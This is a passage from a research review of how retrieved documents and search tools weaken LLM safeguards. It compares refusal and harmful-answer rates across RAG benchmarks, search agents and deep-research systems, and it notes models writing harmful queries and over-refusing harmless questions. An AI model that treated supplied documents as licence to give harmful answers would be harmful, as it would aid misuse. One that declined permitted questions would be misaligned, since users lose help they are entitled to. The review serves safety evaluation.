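Repurposing makes it harder to distinguish oracle documents from on-topic ones. An experimenter might label the page on shop security as on-topic because it does not state the harmful answer, but a capable model can easily derive the answer from it. More capable models may be able to do this with documents that are less closely related to the harmful request. The accuracy of a document's label therefore depends on how well the experimenter predicts what a generator can derive from it.

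In the other behavior, the model adds harmful details from memory, despite the instruction to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that harmless text on a related subject can prompt the model to recall unsafe information from its training. If so, some of Llama-3-8B's new unsafe answers used information it had already learned, and the documents made it more likely to output that information. The random-document check makes this plausible because some models readily went beyond their documents on harmless questions. It does not prove that they do so on harmful questions, where safety training should make this less likely.

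The two behaviors need different remedies. An operator could reduce repurposing by removing more of the documents that a model might exploit, but would also lose useful material. Removing documents would do less to prevent a model from filling in harmful details from memory, because those details are not in the collection. A filter on the finished answers would address that behavior more directly.

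Later experiments give some support to the idea that models fill in missing content from memory, but not for every model. Nawal and colleagues, who chose the web page in advance, report that the harmful content in their models' answers came from the model, not the page. But when Indira Saravanan and Fraser supplied on-topic documents that didn't contain the answer, most of their newer models returned to roughly their baseline rates of harmful answers, and only Qwen-2.5-7B stayed clearly above its baseline.

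## Search agents whose retrieval was made better or worse

An and colleagues used the same retriever throughout, so their results cannot show whether a better or worse one would have changed the models' safety. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) varied the retriever in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*. The models' safety hardly changed when the retriever found more relevant documents, as it should have if the documents' content were making the models less safe. The researchers concluded that the presence of retrieved text makes models less safe, regardless of how much is retrieved or how accurately.

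Their systems were search agents, which are language models with a search tool. A search agent chooses whether to search, writes its own queries and can search several times before it answers. In the RAG systems described so far, the software searches once and uses the user's question as the query.

### Refusals with and without search

Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini and four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Each model answered without search, as an agent that searched Wikipedia, and as two agents that searched the web with DuckDuckGo, one built with the Agno framework and the other with AutoGen. Every agent ran with and without a safety prompt, which contained instructions to consider ethical and legal problems before searching and to check the answer afterwards. They also tested "uncensored" versions of the open models, which a third party had altered to remove the internal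 signal behind refusals.

These are the refusal rates of two of the models, with 95% intervals, on unsafe questions from XSTest, a set of 200:

| System | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen with safety prompt | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 96% ± 3 | – | 98% ± 2 | – |
| Uncensored model alone | 6% ± 4 | – | 79% ± 6 | – |
| Wikipedia agent | 68% ± 9 | 84% ± 7 | 86% ± 5 | 97% ± 3 |
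| Web agent (Agno) | 55% ± 9 | 77% ± 8 | 88% ± 5 | 87% ± 5 |
| Web agent (AutoGen) | 82% ± 7 | 85% ± 7 | 88% ± 5 | 90% ± 4 |

Both models clearly refused less often as agents. (Qwen's intervals are wider than 200 answers would produce. They fit a sample of about 110, so some answers were probably missing.)

The paper also argues that refusals fall further as access broadens from Wikipedia to the web, but the table supports this much less clearly. One of Qwen's web agents refused less often than its Wikipedia agent, and the other refused more often. The two web agents used the same generator and search engine, yet their refusal rates differed by 27 points, about as much as the 28-point gap between Qwen alone and Qwen with Wikipedia. Their frameworks have different prompts and browse pages differently. Either difference could explain the gap between the web agents, but the presence of retrieval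 can't, because both agents retrieve.

The comparison with uncensored models also needs care. Llama's agents refused almost as few XSTest questions as its uncensored version, but that version still refused 79% of them, so uncensoring had not removed much of the model's tendency to refuse. Qwen's uncensored version refused only 6%, and Qwen's agents all refused far more.

Safety prompts had uneven effects. According to the paper, they restored the original refusal rate in only one case, but its results include other such cases. On SafeArena, a set of 250 harmful tasks for web agents, the prompt raised the refusal rate of Llama's AutoGen agent from 61% to 82%, the same rate as Llama alone. With GPT-4o-mini as the Wikipedia agent, the same kind of prompt lowered the refusal rate on XSTest from 85% to 76%. It's also unclear how the prompt helps when it does. It invites the agent to reword a query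 or explain why it can't proceed, so it may change which documents the agent reads or stop the agent from searching at all.

Refusal rates fell less for larger models. On XSTest, Gemma with 1 billion parameters refused 31 percentage points less often as a Wikipedia agent than alone, while the 27-billion-parameter version refused 6 points less often. On SafeArena, the drop was 58 points for the smaller model and 21 for the larger one.

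When an agent refuses less often, harm may not rise by the same amount. An agent asked how to do something dangerous may reply with an encyclopedia-style history of the subject, which isn't a refusal but doesn't help the user much. Yu and colleagues also had a judge score the safety of each answer from 1 to 5. On XSTest, one Llama agent refused 68% of the questions and the uncensored model 78%, but the agent's answers scored as safer, at 4.59 against 4.41. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which an agent called DrugAgent refused 8.7% of harmful requests but gave successful harmful answers to only 1.3%.

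### Three agents with different recall

Yu and colleagues built three Wikipedia agents on Llama-3.2-3B to find out what makes agents less safe. They measured retrieval on HoVer, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. Their metric was Recall@5, the share of relevant documents that appear in the top five results.

| Agent | Documents per search | Search steps | Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 1 | 1 | 26.7% |
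| Multi-step | 10 | 4 | 16.8% |
| Optimized multi-step | 10 | 4 | 49.7% |

Llama's refusals and safety scores fell when it answered as the single-step agent, with one document, instead of alone. They fell only slightly further with the multi-step agent. The optimized agent found about three times as many relevant documents as the ordinary multi-step agent and often scored slightly better on safety.

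The multi-step agents ran more searches and retrieved more documents than the single-step agents, but their recall was lower. If extra documents make a model less safe and missing the relevant ones makes it look safer, the two effects could cancel out and leave safety about the same.

The comparison between the two multi-step agents is cleaner because the number of documents and steps stays fixed while the queries change. But the researchers improved the queries with DSPy, a framework that can tune a model's prompts automatically, so the agent's instructions may have changed as well.

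The bigger problem is that HoVer is harmless. An agent's recall on factual claims doesn't reveal how often it finds the answer to a harmful question, which depends first of all on whether Wikipedia has that answer. The formula from the first section gives an idea of how much this matters. If the agents find answers at their HoVer rates whenever Wikipedia has them, and then respond like Llama-3.1-8B, a larger relative of the model used here (41.3% with the oracle document and 4.3% with on-topic ones), the formula predicts these rates of harmful answers:

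| Share of harmful questions that Wikipedia answers | Multi-step agent | Optimized agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.9% | 6.1% | 1.2 points |
| 50% | 7.4% | 13.5% | 6.1 points |
| 100% | 10.5% | 22.7% | 12.2 points |

The intervals around Llama's refusal rates as an agent are about ±5 points on XSTest and ±8 on SafeArena. A difference of 12 points would probably have been detectable, at least on XSTest, but one of 1.2 points would not. The flat result is therefore what we would expect either if accuracy doesn't matter or if Wikipedia rarely contains the answers to these questions.

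The agents' queries add more uncertainty. An agent may turn a harmful question into a milder search, and better search terms would then retrieve better harmless documents. That might explain why the optimized agent was often slightly safer.

An appendix to the paper gives a reason to think that the retrieval system matters. Yu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B an embedding retriever, ColBERTv2, which also searched Wikipedia. This agent refused 68% of the XSTest questions and 36% of the SafeArena tasks, compared with 86% and 65% for the ordinary Wikipedia agent. The researchers take this as confirmation that any kind of retrieval reduces safety. Refusals did fall with both retrievers, but they fell 18 and 29 percentage points further with ColBERTv2, even though the generator and the encyclopedia were the same. The new retriever may have found more useful documents, or the change of framework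 from Agno to DSPy may have altered the agent's behavior for other reasons.

### What else changes when a model becomes an agent

An agent differs from the bare model in its instructions and tools as well as its documents. To show that the presence of documents is enough to lower safety, the experiment would have needed an agent whose search tool returned irrelevant documents, and it did not include one. Results from fixed-context tests suggest that the presence of documents alone is not enough. In the study by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, Ministral-3-8B gave far fewer harmful answers with random documents than with no documents, and Nawal and colleagues identify the retrieved page itself as one of the causes of harm.

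An arm with the full prompt but no documents would help here, as it would have for An and colleagues. The experimenter could either disable the agent's search tool or have it return an empty page.

Some evidence suggests that adding tools can reduce refusals even when the search does not change. Yu and colleagues compared the Agno web agent with a version that also had a calculator, a Python interpreter, file and email access, and a planning tool. With the extra tools, refusals fell from 76% to 66% on a set of questions about social stereotypes. On XSTest they fell from 88% to 85%, which is within the margin of error. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that accept both images and text on the same datasets, with and without tools. With tools, the share of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points. For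 Claude Opus 4.6, which had the lowest rate without tools, it rose from 13.6% to 18.1%.

*Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) looks for the cause in the model's internal activity. It measures how each component of an agent's context shifts that activity along a direction that earlier research had linked to refusal. This could help separate the effect of a tool's description from that of a retrieved page, but a weaker refusal signal does not by itself show that the model gave a harmful answer.

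The study's test on harmless questions does not settle whether search makes Llama more willing to answer in general. On 250 harmless XSTest prompts, Llama's safety score was 4.39 alone and 4.45 as a web agent, a difference well within chance. Yu and colleagues infer that harmful prompts trigger the problem "rather than retrieval per se", which fits poorly with their conclusion that the presence of documents is enough. The safety score is also the wrong measure here, since answers to harmless questions are seldom harmful. XSTest's harmless prompts resemble harmful ones and exist to catch over-refusal, so counting refusals would have been a better test.

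### One index for four kinds of system

Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, kept much more of the setup fixed. Their systems all received the same harmful questions, had the same judge, and searched the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia with BM25. The model either answered alone, received the results of one search on the user's exact question (ordinary RAG), or worked as an agent that could make up to three searches. For two of the models they also trained the agent to search better. These are the rates of harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests:

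| Model | Alone | Ordinary RAG | Agent | Agent trained to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 31.3% | 70.4% | 52.7% | 63.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.3% | 51.0% | 27.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 8.8% | 17.3% | 7.9% | – |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B | 1.9% | 11.4% | 11.2% | – |

Ordinary RAG was more harmful than the untrained agent for all three Qwen models. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to the agent's ability to skip the search, whereas ordinary RAG always adds documents. On this set, the largest Qwen model was no more harmful as an agent than alone, but ordinary RAG nearly doubled its harm rate. An agent's overall harm rate is thus an average over the questions where it searched and those where it didn't. Two agents with different retrievers could have the same harm rate because one reads worse documents and the other searches more often.

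As in the study by An and colleagues, the instructions changed along with the documents.

The researchers also sorted the agents' answers by search behavior. On StrongREJECT and a second set of harmful requests, harm rates were lowest when the agent did not search and highest when the judge flagged at least one of its queries as unsafe. Across the agents, unsafe searching and harmful answers were correlated (r = 0.75). This comparison has the same weakness as the earlier study's split by document safety, because the researchers did not assign the agents to search or not. An agent that is going to refuse has little reason to search, while one that is going to comply will probably write an unsafe query and then give a harmful answer, even if the search results add nothing.

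Zhan and colleagues got a better estimate by intervening. When they blocked the trained Qwen-2.5-7B agent's unsafe queries, its harm rate on StrongREJECT fell only from 36.3% to 31.1%. When they instead removed unsafe documents from the results, it fell to 35.2%, a change no larger than the variation between runs. The judge may have missed some unsafe queries and documents, but the small effects suggest that much of the correlation reflects the agent's willingness to help rather than what it found.

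They had far more success changing the generator. They trained the same model on a mixture of harmless and harmful requests, rewarding correct answers to the harmless ones, safe and helpful replies to the harmful ones, and safe search queries. Its harm rate on StrongREJECT fell to 0.2%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. But it now ran a search for only 4.9% of StrongREJECT requests, down from 68.6%. The agent hardly ever retrieves anything in response to a harmful request, so an end-to-end test reveals little about how it would handle a harmful document, though a fixed-context test could show this.

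### Models trained to search

Training a model to search appears to make it less safe in the table above, but the effect depends on the training algorithm. The trained agents in the table learned through PPO, a common reinforcement learning method that rewards a model for good results as it practices a task. When Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B with a related method called GRPO, its harm rate was 20.0%, lower than the untrained agent's 27.3%.

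Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, compared Qwen and Llama models before and after they were trained to search. Both versions could search, so the comparison isolates the effect of the training better than one between a chatbot and an agent. In ordinary use, the two versions refused harmful requests about equally. On a scale from 0 to 100, Qwen scored 91.8 before the training and 92.5 after it, and Llama scored 96.2 before and 97.1 after.

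The models often refused and then searched for something harmless. When asked how to launder money, for instance, Qwen searched for the legal consequences of doing so. Llama, however, wrote harmful queries in 57.1% of cases with web search, and because its refusal score stayed high, a test that checked only its answers would have missed them.

When the researchers induced the models to search before they could refuse, safety fell in both versions, and it fell further in those trained to search. The order of searching and refusing can therefore change the result even with the same retriever. In this condition, GRPO reduced the safety of queries more than PPO did. Zhan and colleagues found the reverse for answers in ordinary use, but the two studies used different requests, judges and measures, so they may not conflict.

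Yang and colleagues obtained similar results whether the models searched Wikipedia with an embedding retriever or the web through Google. This gives Yu and colleagues some support, since a large change in the source of documents made little difference. But none of the three measures scored the retrieved documents, so Google may not have returned harmful answers more often than the Wikipedia search did.

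### Newer systems and company reports

Newer models also refuse less often inside research agents than on their own. *SciHazard* (2026) put harmful science questions to ordinary models and to deep-research systems, which carry out many searches and write a report. OpenAI's o3 rejected 82.2% of the questions, and its o3 Deep Research product rejected 45.0%. For o3-mini, the rejection rate fell from 73.2% to 34.2% when the researchers ran it in DeerFlow, an open framework.

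The DeerFlow comparison is more informative because it uses the same questions and underlying model, whereas a company may have trained its research product differently from its chat model. Neither comparison controls for prompts or tools. When these systems did answer, their answers were about as harmful on average as those of the models alone, so the main change was in how often they answered.

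The companies could run a cleaner test by giving the same harmful questions to the same model with search switched on and off, but their published safety results mostly don't make this comparison. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives a violation rate of 0.00 for xAI's own set of harmful chat requests and 0.30 for AgentHarm, a set of malicious tasks for agents. The two sets contain different requests, and the card doesn't compare results with search on and off. The safety scores for chat and for agents in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also come from separate evaluations. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* bases its assessment of chemical and biological risks on use without external tools, so it has a baseline but no results with tools to compare it to.

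When OpenAI measured how often ChatGPT agent made factual errors, it compared the agent to o3 with browsing enabled, because the agent can always browse and the earlier figures for o3 came from tests without browsing. It would make sense to match browsing access in tests with harmful questions too.

Outside researchers sometimes cannot run the baseline. Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, a risk assessment of AI Overviews and AI Mode, notes that users cannot disable either feature. The testers ran more than 2,600 interactions through accounts set to ages 11 and 15, and reported failures, including missed signs of a crisis and instructions for making deepfakes. Google objected that the prompts were not typical and that it could not reproduce many of the results, according to eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists*.

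## The same harmful questions under four document conditions

The tests with live searches did not control whether a document contained the harmful answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser, of the University of Ottawa, removed the search in their benchmark, RAG-Safety-Bench. Each model gets the same harmful question four times: with no documents, with an oracle document, with on-topic documents and with random documents.

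### Building the questions and documents

The researchers adapted their list of harms from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. The list has 20 subcategories in six families: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, nonviolent crimes, hate, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm. They left out privacy and copyright because Wikipedia should contain little private or copyrighted material. They also left out specialized advice, such as medical questions, and requests to write harmful content.

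For each subcategory, they picked Wikipedia articles likely to contain dangerous detail and gave them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. Claude first judged whether each article held specific information that could help someone cause harm, such as methods, quantities or materials. They instructed Claude in the prompt to reject doubtful articles. For each article it accepted, Claude wrote questions that a user might type, identified the passages that answered them, and summarized what a harmful answer would contain, to serve as the reference answer.

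This produced 987 questions, spread very unevenly. Explosives account for 304 of them and cyberattacks for 135, but only 8 are about biological weapons and 7 about radiological ones. The published results therefore use a balanced set of 346 questions, with at most 20 from each subcategory. Only five questions in this set are about biological weapons, so one answer changes a model's rate in that category by 20 percentage points.

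OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini then classified whether the exact text the models would receive answered the question fully, partly or not at all. A question stayed in the balanced set only if the oracle text answered it at least partly and the on-topic text did not answer it. In the final set, the oracle text fully answers 200 questions (57.8%) and partly answers the other 146 (42.2%).

The filter kept only on-topic contexts that GPT-4.1-mini judged not to contain the answer, so the claim that none of them contains it is only as reliable as that judgment. The filter also can't rule out repurposing. Some of the partial answers in the oracle condition may simply be due to truncation, because the models saw only about the first 12,000 characters of each article and would have missed a passage near the end of a long one.

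### Correct answers and flagged answers

Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, compared each response with the reference answer. It marked a response as correct if it conveyed at least one of the specific facts or one workable method from the reference, whatever warnings came with it. These are the shares of the 346 harmful questions that each model answered correctly:

| Model | No documents | Oracle | On-topic | Random |
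|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The margin of error for a rate near 40% is about 5 points, so Llama and Phi are tied in the oracle condition.

An answer can count as correct here without being complete. Ministral answered about 314 questions correctly when given the oracle document, but only 200 of the oracle documents fully answered their question. So at least about 114 of its correct answers came with documents that held only part of the answer.

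Two people checked 100 of Claude's labels and agreed with 95% to 96% of them. But Claude returned no valid label for 5% of the 6,920 responses, and the researchers counted these as incorrect. If especially dangerous responses were more likely to go unlabelled, the table understates the harm. In the most extreme case, if all of the roughly 346 unlabelled responses were correct harmful answers in the oracle condition, the average rate there would be 86% instead of 66%.

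Three safety judges (LlamaGuard-3-8B, ShieldGemma-2B and WildGuard) also labelled every response, and a response counted as harmful if at least two of them flagged it. As the researchers had predicted, the judges often disagreed. Over all models and conditions, at least two judges flagged 17.4% of responses, while the correct-answer rates in the table average 24.3%. Many of the correct but unflagged responses that the researchers read looked like descriptions of historical events or concerned nonviolent crimes. In others, the model gave the harmful information but added that it was for educational purposes only.

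By both measures, every model had its highest harm rate in the oracle condition, but the worst model depends on the measure. Ministral gave the most correct harmful answers with oracle documents, while the safety judges flagged Qwen's responses most often. An operator concerned about users getting usable instructions should probably give more weight to the correct-answer rates, since a disclaimer doesn't make instructions less usable.

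The safety judges flagged Phi least often both with and without documents, followed by Llama. This partly supports a claim by An and colleagues that the safest model without documents is likely to be the safest with them. Qwen is the exception, ranking third safest without documents and least safe with the oracle document. The correct-answer rates show a smaller reversal, with Qwen's rate about 10 points lower than Gemma's without documents and 8 points higher with the oracle document.

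Harm rates generally rose most on questions about non-biological weapons, drugs, assault, terrorism and cyberattacks. Indira Saravanan and Fraser suggest that answering these questions requires technical information that a model may not have until a document supplies it. Ministral and Qwen also answered questions about suicide and self-harm more often.

Without documents, a model may fail to give a harmful answer either because it refuses or because it doesn't know the answer. The oracle document supplies the answer, so the rise from the baseline to the oracle condition doesn't necessarily mean that safeguards weakened. For example, one of the questions on violent crime asks about the contents of a particular book, and a fully compliant model that had never encountered the book would get it wrong without the document.

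To measure a loss of safeguards, a researcher would have to take the questions that a model refuses on safety grounds without documents and count how many it answers with the oracle document. The paper includes one such case, a question on chemical weapons that Qwen refused without documents and answered directly with the oracle document.

### Reading ability and harmful answers

The researchers' first hypothesis was that models better at using documents for harmless questions would also give more harmful answers in the oracle condition. They tested it with 1,000 harmless questions from MIRAGE:

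| Model | Harmless, no documents | Harmless, oracle | Harmless, mixed | Harmful, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.3% | 90.1% | 30.2% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5% | 87.8% | 20.4% | 41.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 4.2% | 84.4% | 28.3% | 90.7% |
| Phi-4-14B | 9.6% | 91.9% | 33.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.6% | 82.4% | 24.1% | 82.9% |

The two oracle columns correlate at −0.70, the opposite of the prediction. Indira Saravanan and Fraser suggest that larger and more capable models may also have better safeguards. In their abstract, they report an inverse relationship between the two abilities.

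Five models are far too few to establish this. If the two abilities were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would appear about 19% of the time (p ≈ 0.19). The 95% interval runs from about −0.98 to +0.48, so the data are also compatible with a moderate relationship in the predicted direction. The harmless scores span less than 10 points, so small errors in any of them could change the result.

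Llama's harmless score is especially doubtful because Llama-3.1-8B filtered MIRAGE's questions, which favors it over the other four models. If that score were 80% instead of 87.8%, the correlation would shrink to −0.13.

The harmless scores are more useful for detecting poor reading comprehension, the problem that made Gemma-7B look safe in the study by An and colleagues. All five models answered more than 80% of the harmless questions when given the oracle chunk. But the answers to the harmful questions were in articles of up to 12,000 characters, which are harder to search than MIRAGE's short chunks.

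Weak reading is an unlikely explanation for Llama and Phi's rates of about 41%. Ministral and Qwen had the two lowest scores on the harmless oracle questions, yet they found the harmful answer in more than 80% of the same articles. Llama and Phi probably withheld many answers they could have given.

Ministral scored higher on harmful questions than on harmless ones, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. MIRAGE requires an exact match to the reference answer, while Claude gave credit for partial answers to the harmful questions. For the same reason, subtracting one score from the other would not reliably estimate how often a model refused.

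### An unexplained drop in the mixed setting

The scores in the mixed column range from 20% to 33%. In the original MIRAGE experiments, mixed accuracy ranged from 74% to 87%, and Qwen2-7B, the predecessor of the Qwen model tested here, scored 83.7%. Reading ability is unlikely to have fallen by 60 points from one version to the next.

The two mixtures probably differ. Park and colleagues always included a relevant chunk, while Indira Saravanan and Fraser describe their mixture as distractors plus "a capped amount of answer-bearing evidence". If the cap cut the relevant text short, many contexts may not have contained the answer.

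A rough calculation shows how many would have to be missing it. Suppose that a share *a* of the mixed contexts still contained the answer, that the models read those as well as they read the oracle chunk, and that they otherwise did no better than with no documents:

mixed accuracy = a × oracle accuracy + (1 − a) × no-document accuracy

Solving for *a* gives 19% for Llama, 26% for Qwen, and 29% to 30% for the other three. These estimates are fairly close, as expected if all five models received the same contexts and most of those contexts lacked the answer. To explain the results on their own, distractors would have had to lower accuracy by 56 to 67 points. In the original experiments, moving from one relevant chunk to five mixed chunks lowered accuracy by only 4 to 9 points. A difference in the prompt could also have contributed, since the original MIRAGE prompts contain only the question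 and the context, with no instruction about when to decline.

Until someone explains the drop, the mixed scores are poor evidence of how well these models handle distractors. The conclusions about harmful questions don't depend on those scores.

### Documents on the subject without the answer

Under the second hypothesis, the researchers expected harmful answers to be most common in the oracle condition, and this held for every model. They also expected on-topic documents to raise the harm rate above the baseline, because text about a dangerous subject might lead a model to recall harmful information from its training. If context length alone caused any increase, random documents would have the same effect.

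According to the safety judges, Gemma, Llama and Ministral had harm rates near or below their baselines when given on-topic documents. Phi's rate was slightly above its baseline but still very low. Only Qwen remained clearly more harmful than it was without documents.

Qwen stands out much less on correct-answer rates. Its rate rose from 15.9% to 17.3%, or about five more questions out of 346, which could easily be chance. Phi's rose by about eight questions. So most of the additional Qwen responses that the safety judges flagged did not match the reference answers.

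An example from the paper may explain the difference. When Qwen was given on-topic documents with the chemical weapons question, it replied that they did not contain the details, then listed considerations for carrying out the task anyway. The list was fairly general, so a safety judge might flag it for assisting with the request while the accuracy judge found none of the specific content it checks for. On-topic documents seem to have made Qwen more likely to engage with harmful requests, but there is only weak evidence that they made it more useful to someone with bad intentions.

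This comparison is complicated by a change in instructions. As in the study by An and colleagues, the model was instructed to use only its own knowledge in the baseline and only the documents in the other conditions. A model that followed the documents-only instruction perfectly would never give the harmful answer with on-topic documents, because those documents do not contain it. The instruction therefore lowers the rate of harmful answers in the on-topic condition, while the documents' subject matter may raise it. If the two effects were about equal, the rate would match the baseline and the documents would appear to have had no effect.

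Gemma's correct-answer rate fell from 25.7% to 8.7%, which suggests that the instruction can have a large effect. Ministral still answered 18.8% of the questions (about 65) correctly with documents that supposedly lacked the answers. Those answers must have come from the model's memory, inference from related facts, or information in the documents that the audit missed.

An and colleagues found that allowing models to use their own knowledge as well as the documents made little difference to safety. But their documents came from a live search and may often have contained usable information. The permission should matter more when the documents lack the answer, because the model then has to rely on its own knowledge. Repeating the on-topic condition with this permission would show how many harmful answers the stricter instruction prevents.

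### Two kinds of refusal

The third hypothesis was that refusals would be most common with random documents, mainly because the models would lack information. The distinction between safety refusals and missing-information refusals is established. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) divides refusals into "cannot" and "should not" and places missing information under "cannot".

Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of refusal differ in more than wording. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares what happens inside open models when they refuse for lack of knowledge and when they refuse for safety. The two share some internal structure, but features specific to each appear in the models' final layers. The researchers isolated these features with a controlled training procedure, so the features may look different in an ordinary chatbot.

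RAG-Safety-Bench classifies refusals by their wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the 4,065 responses already identified as refusals and labelled each as a safety refusal, a missing-information refusal or "other". Two people checked 100 of the labels. Each agreed with Claude on about 85% of them, and they agreed with each other on 92%.

Almost all their disagreements with Claude were over responses that the people did not consider refusals. In these, the model first said it lacked the documents or information, then answered from general knowledge, as Qwen did in the chemical weapons example. The count of missing-information refusals therefore probably includes some actual answers, and these are likely to be most common when the documents lack the answer.

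Some refusals gave both reasons. Gemma declined one question about radiological weapons because the documents did not cover it and because the subject was unethical, and Claude labelled the response "other". A separate label for each reason would have kept this information.

Refusals for missing information generally became more common with on-topic documents and even more common with random ones, as the researchers had predicted. Without documents, Phi refused the question about the violent book on safety grounds. With random documents, it replied that the documents were about gardening and plants and that they did not mention the book. Both responses are harmless, but only the safety refusal is evidence of a safeguard.

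A response can also be neither a refusal nor harmful. Of the 6,920 responses, 2,855 were not refusals, and the safety judges flagged about 1,200 responses in total, so at least 1,650, or 24% of all responses, were neither. For example, Phi answered a question about intercepting network traffic by warning that this was illegal and explaining how to protect a network. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* reports a similar result for GPT-6-Luna, which refused 46.0% of harmful requests but gave successful harmful answers to only 2.7%.

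### Why random documents flatter a model

All five models gave the fewest harmful answers with random documents. This does not seem to be a sign of strong safeguards, because the models that did best with random documents should then also do well with the oracle document. Ministral had the second-lowest correct-answer rate with random documents but the highest with the oracle document. Phi had the highest rate with random documents and, narrowly, the lowest with the oracle document. The differences with random documents amount to only a few answers, from one for Llama to 11 for Phi, so that ranking is mostly noise.

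Tests with harmless questions show how easily a model can appear cautious when its documents are no help. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, tested Qwen-2.5-7B on short factual questions in Chinese. These are the shares it declined to answer:

| Context | Questions declined |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.7% |
| Ten passages without the answer | 36.3% |
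| One passage with the answer and nine without | 0% |

With ten unhelpful passages, the model also declined 35.5% of the questions it could normally answer from memory. These passages were the kind a search might return by mistake, so they resemble on-topic documents more than random ones.

The instruction to use only the documents probably strengthens this effect. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave that instruction to three small models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, without telling them when to decline. The three models attempted about 92% of the questions on average when the passages contained the answer. When the answer was missing, Llama attempted 3.0% of one question set and 3.6% of another, and Qwen attempted 0% and 0.6%.

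Safety training can't explain these results, because the questions were harmless. If they had been harmful, Llama and Qwen would have looked almost perfectly safe. However, the required output format may have encouraged the models to decline, since it made them choose between "answer" and "abstain" before writing anything else. The effect also varies between models, as Phi-4-mini still attempted 26.7% of the questions in one set when the passages lacked the answer.

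Setiawan did not test the same passages without the instruction, so his experiment cannot separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the missing answer. Still, a model that declines nearly every harmless question under these conditions will decline most harmful ones for the same reason. Adding harmless questions with random documents to RAG-Safety-Bench would show how much of the apparent safety in that condition is unrelated to whether the questions are harmful.

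### Unequal documents

The conditions also differ in how much text they contain. The paper's overview describes the oracle condition as a set of documents, one of which contains the answer, but in the final version the models received only that document. In the on-topic condition, they received three documents for 344 of the 346 questions and two for the rest. In the random condition, they received three documents for 321 questions, two for 24 and one for the remaining question.

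The lengths for one of the questions, which concerns weapons, show how far apart the conditions can be:

| Condition | Documents | Characters in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1 | 9,217 | 9,217 |
| On-topic | 3 | 12,000; 12,000; 9,864 | 33,864 |
| Random | 3 | 32; 5,012; 3,217 | 8,261 |

One of the random documents is 32 characters long, about the length of a title. The on-topic context is more than three times as long as the oracle context and four times as long as the random one.

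The difference in the number of documents probably matters little for the comparison between oracle and on-topic documents. Two extra documents might distract a model from the answer or, as An and colleagues found when they added documents, make it less safe. But Ministral's correct-answer rates in the two conditions differ by 72 points, and even Phi's differ by 28. The presence of the answer is by far the most plausible reason for gaps that large. A tidier design would replace one of the three on-topic documents with the oracle document and keep the other two.

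The lengths matter more for the claim that a long context alone does not make models unsafe. Indira Saravanan and Fraser base this claim on the low harm rates with random documents. If the question above is typical, those contexts were fairly short, so they were a weak test of length. The models were also restricted to using the documents, which were irrelevant, and this could have led them to decline. A long context might therefore have weakened their safeguards without raising the harm rate. Testing the claim properly would require harmless text of matching length and an instruction that leaves the model free to answer.

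The low rates add to the evidence against Yu and colleagues' claim that the mere presence of retrieved text makes models less safe, unless the instruction hid the effect in all five models.

The five models are also small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers ran each only once. They tested no commercial models because the questions would have violated the providers' terms of service. Stronger models may have better safeguards, but they may also be better at deriving a harmful answer from on-topic documents, so it is unclear how their results would differ. The benchmark is public, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser encourage researchers with internal access to commercial models to run it on them and publish the results.

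## Fixed web pages that differ in relevance, stance and delivery

In the Wikipedia tests, on-topic documents without the answer clearly raised harm for only one model, Qwen-2.5-7B. Nawal and colleagues used ordinary web pages and found that harm rose in most of the models they tested, even when the pages warned against the harmful act. Their framework, AgentREVEAL, fixes the page in advance, then varies its relevance to the request, its stance, and how it reaches the model. The researchers stored a copy of each page so that every model read the same text.

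### Finding and rating the pages

The 320 requests come from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. They cover subjects such as cybercrime, weapons and misinformation, but 80 of them ask for copyrighted text. *HarmURLBench* (2026) contains the 1,405 matching pages and is open only to identified researchers.

A language model wrote the search queries, and GPT-4 rated the retrieved pages from 1 to 5 on relevance (unrelated to closely matched) and stance (opposing the request to enabling it). For each request, the researchers kept up to one page at each stance level, all with a relevance of at least 3. Two people re-rated 300 pages and mostly agreed with GPT-4, more closely on relevance than on stance.

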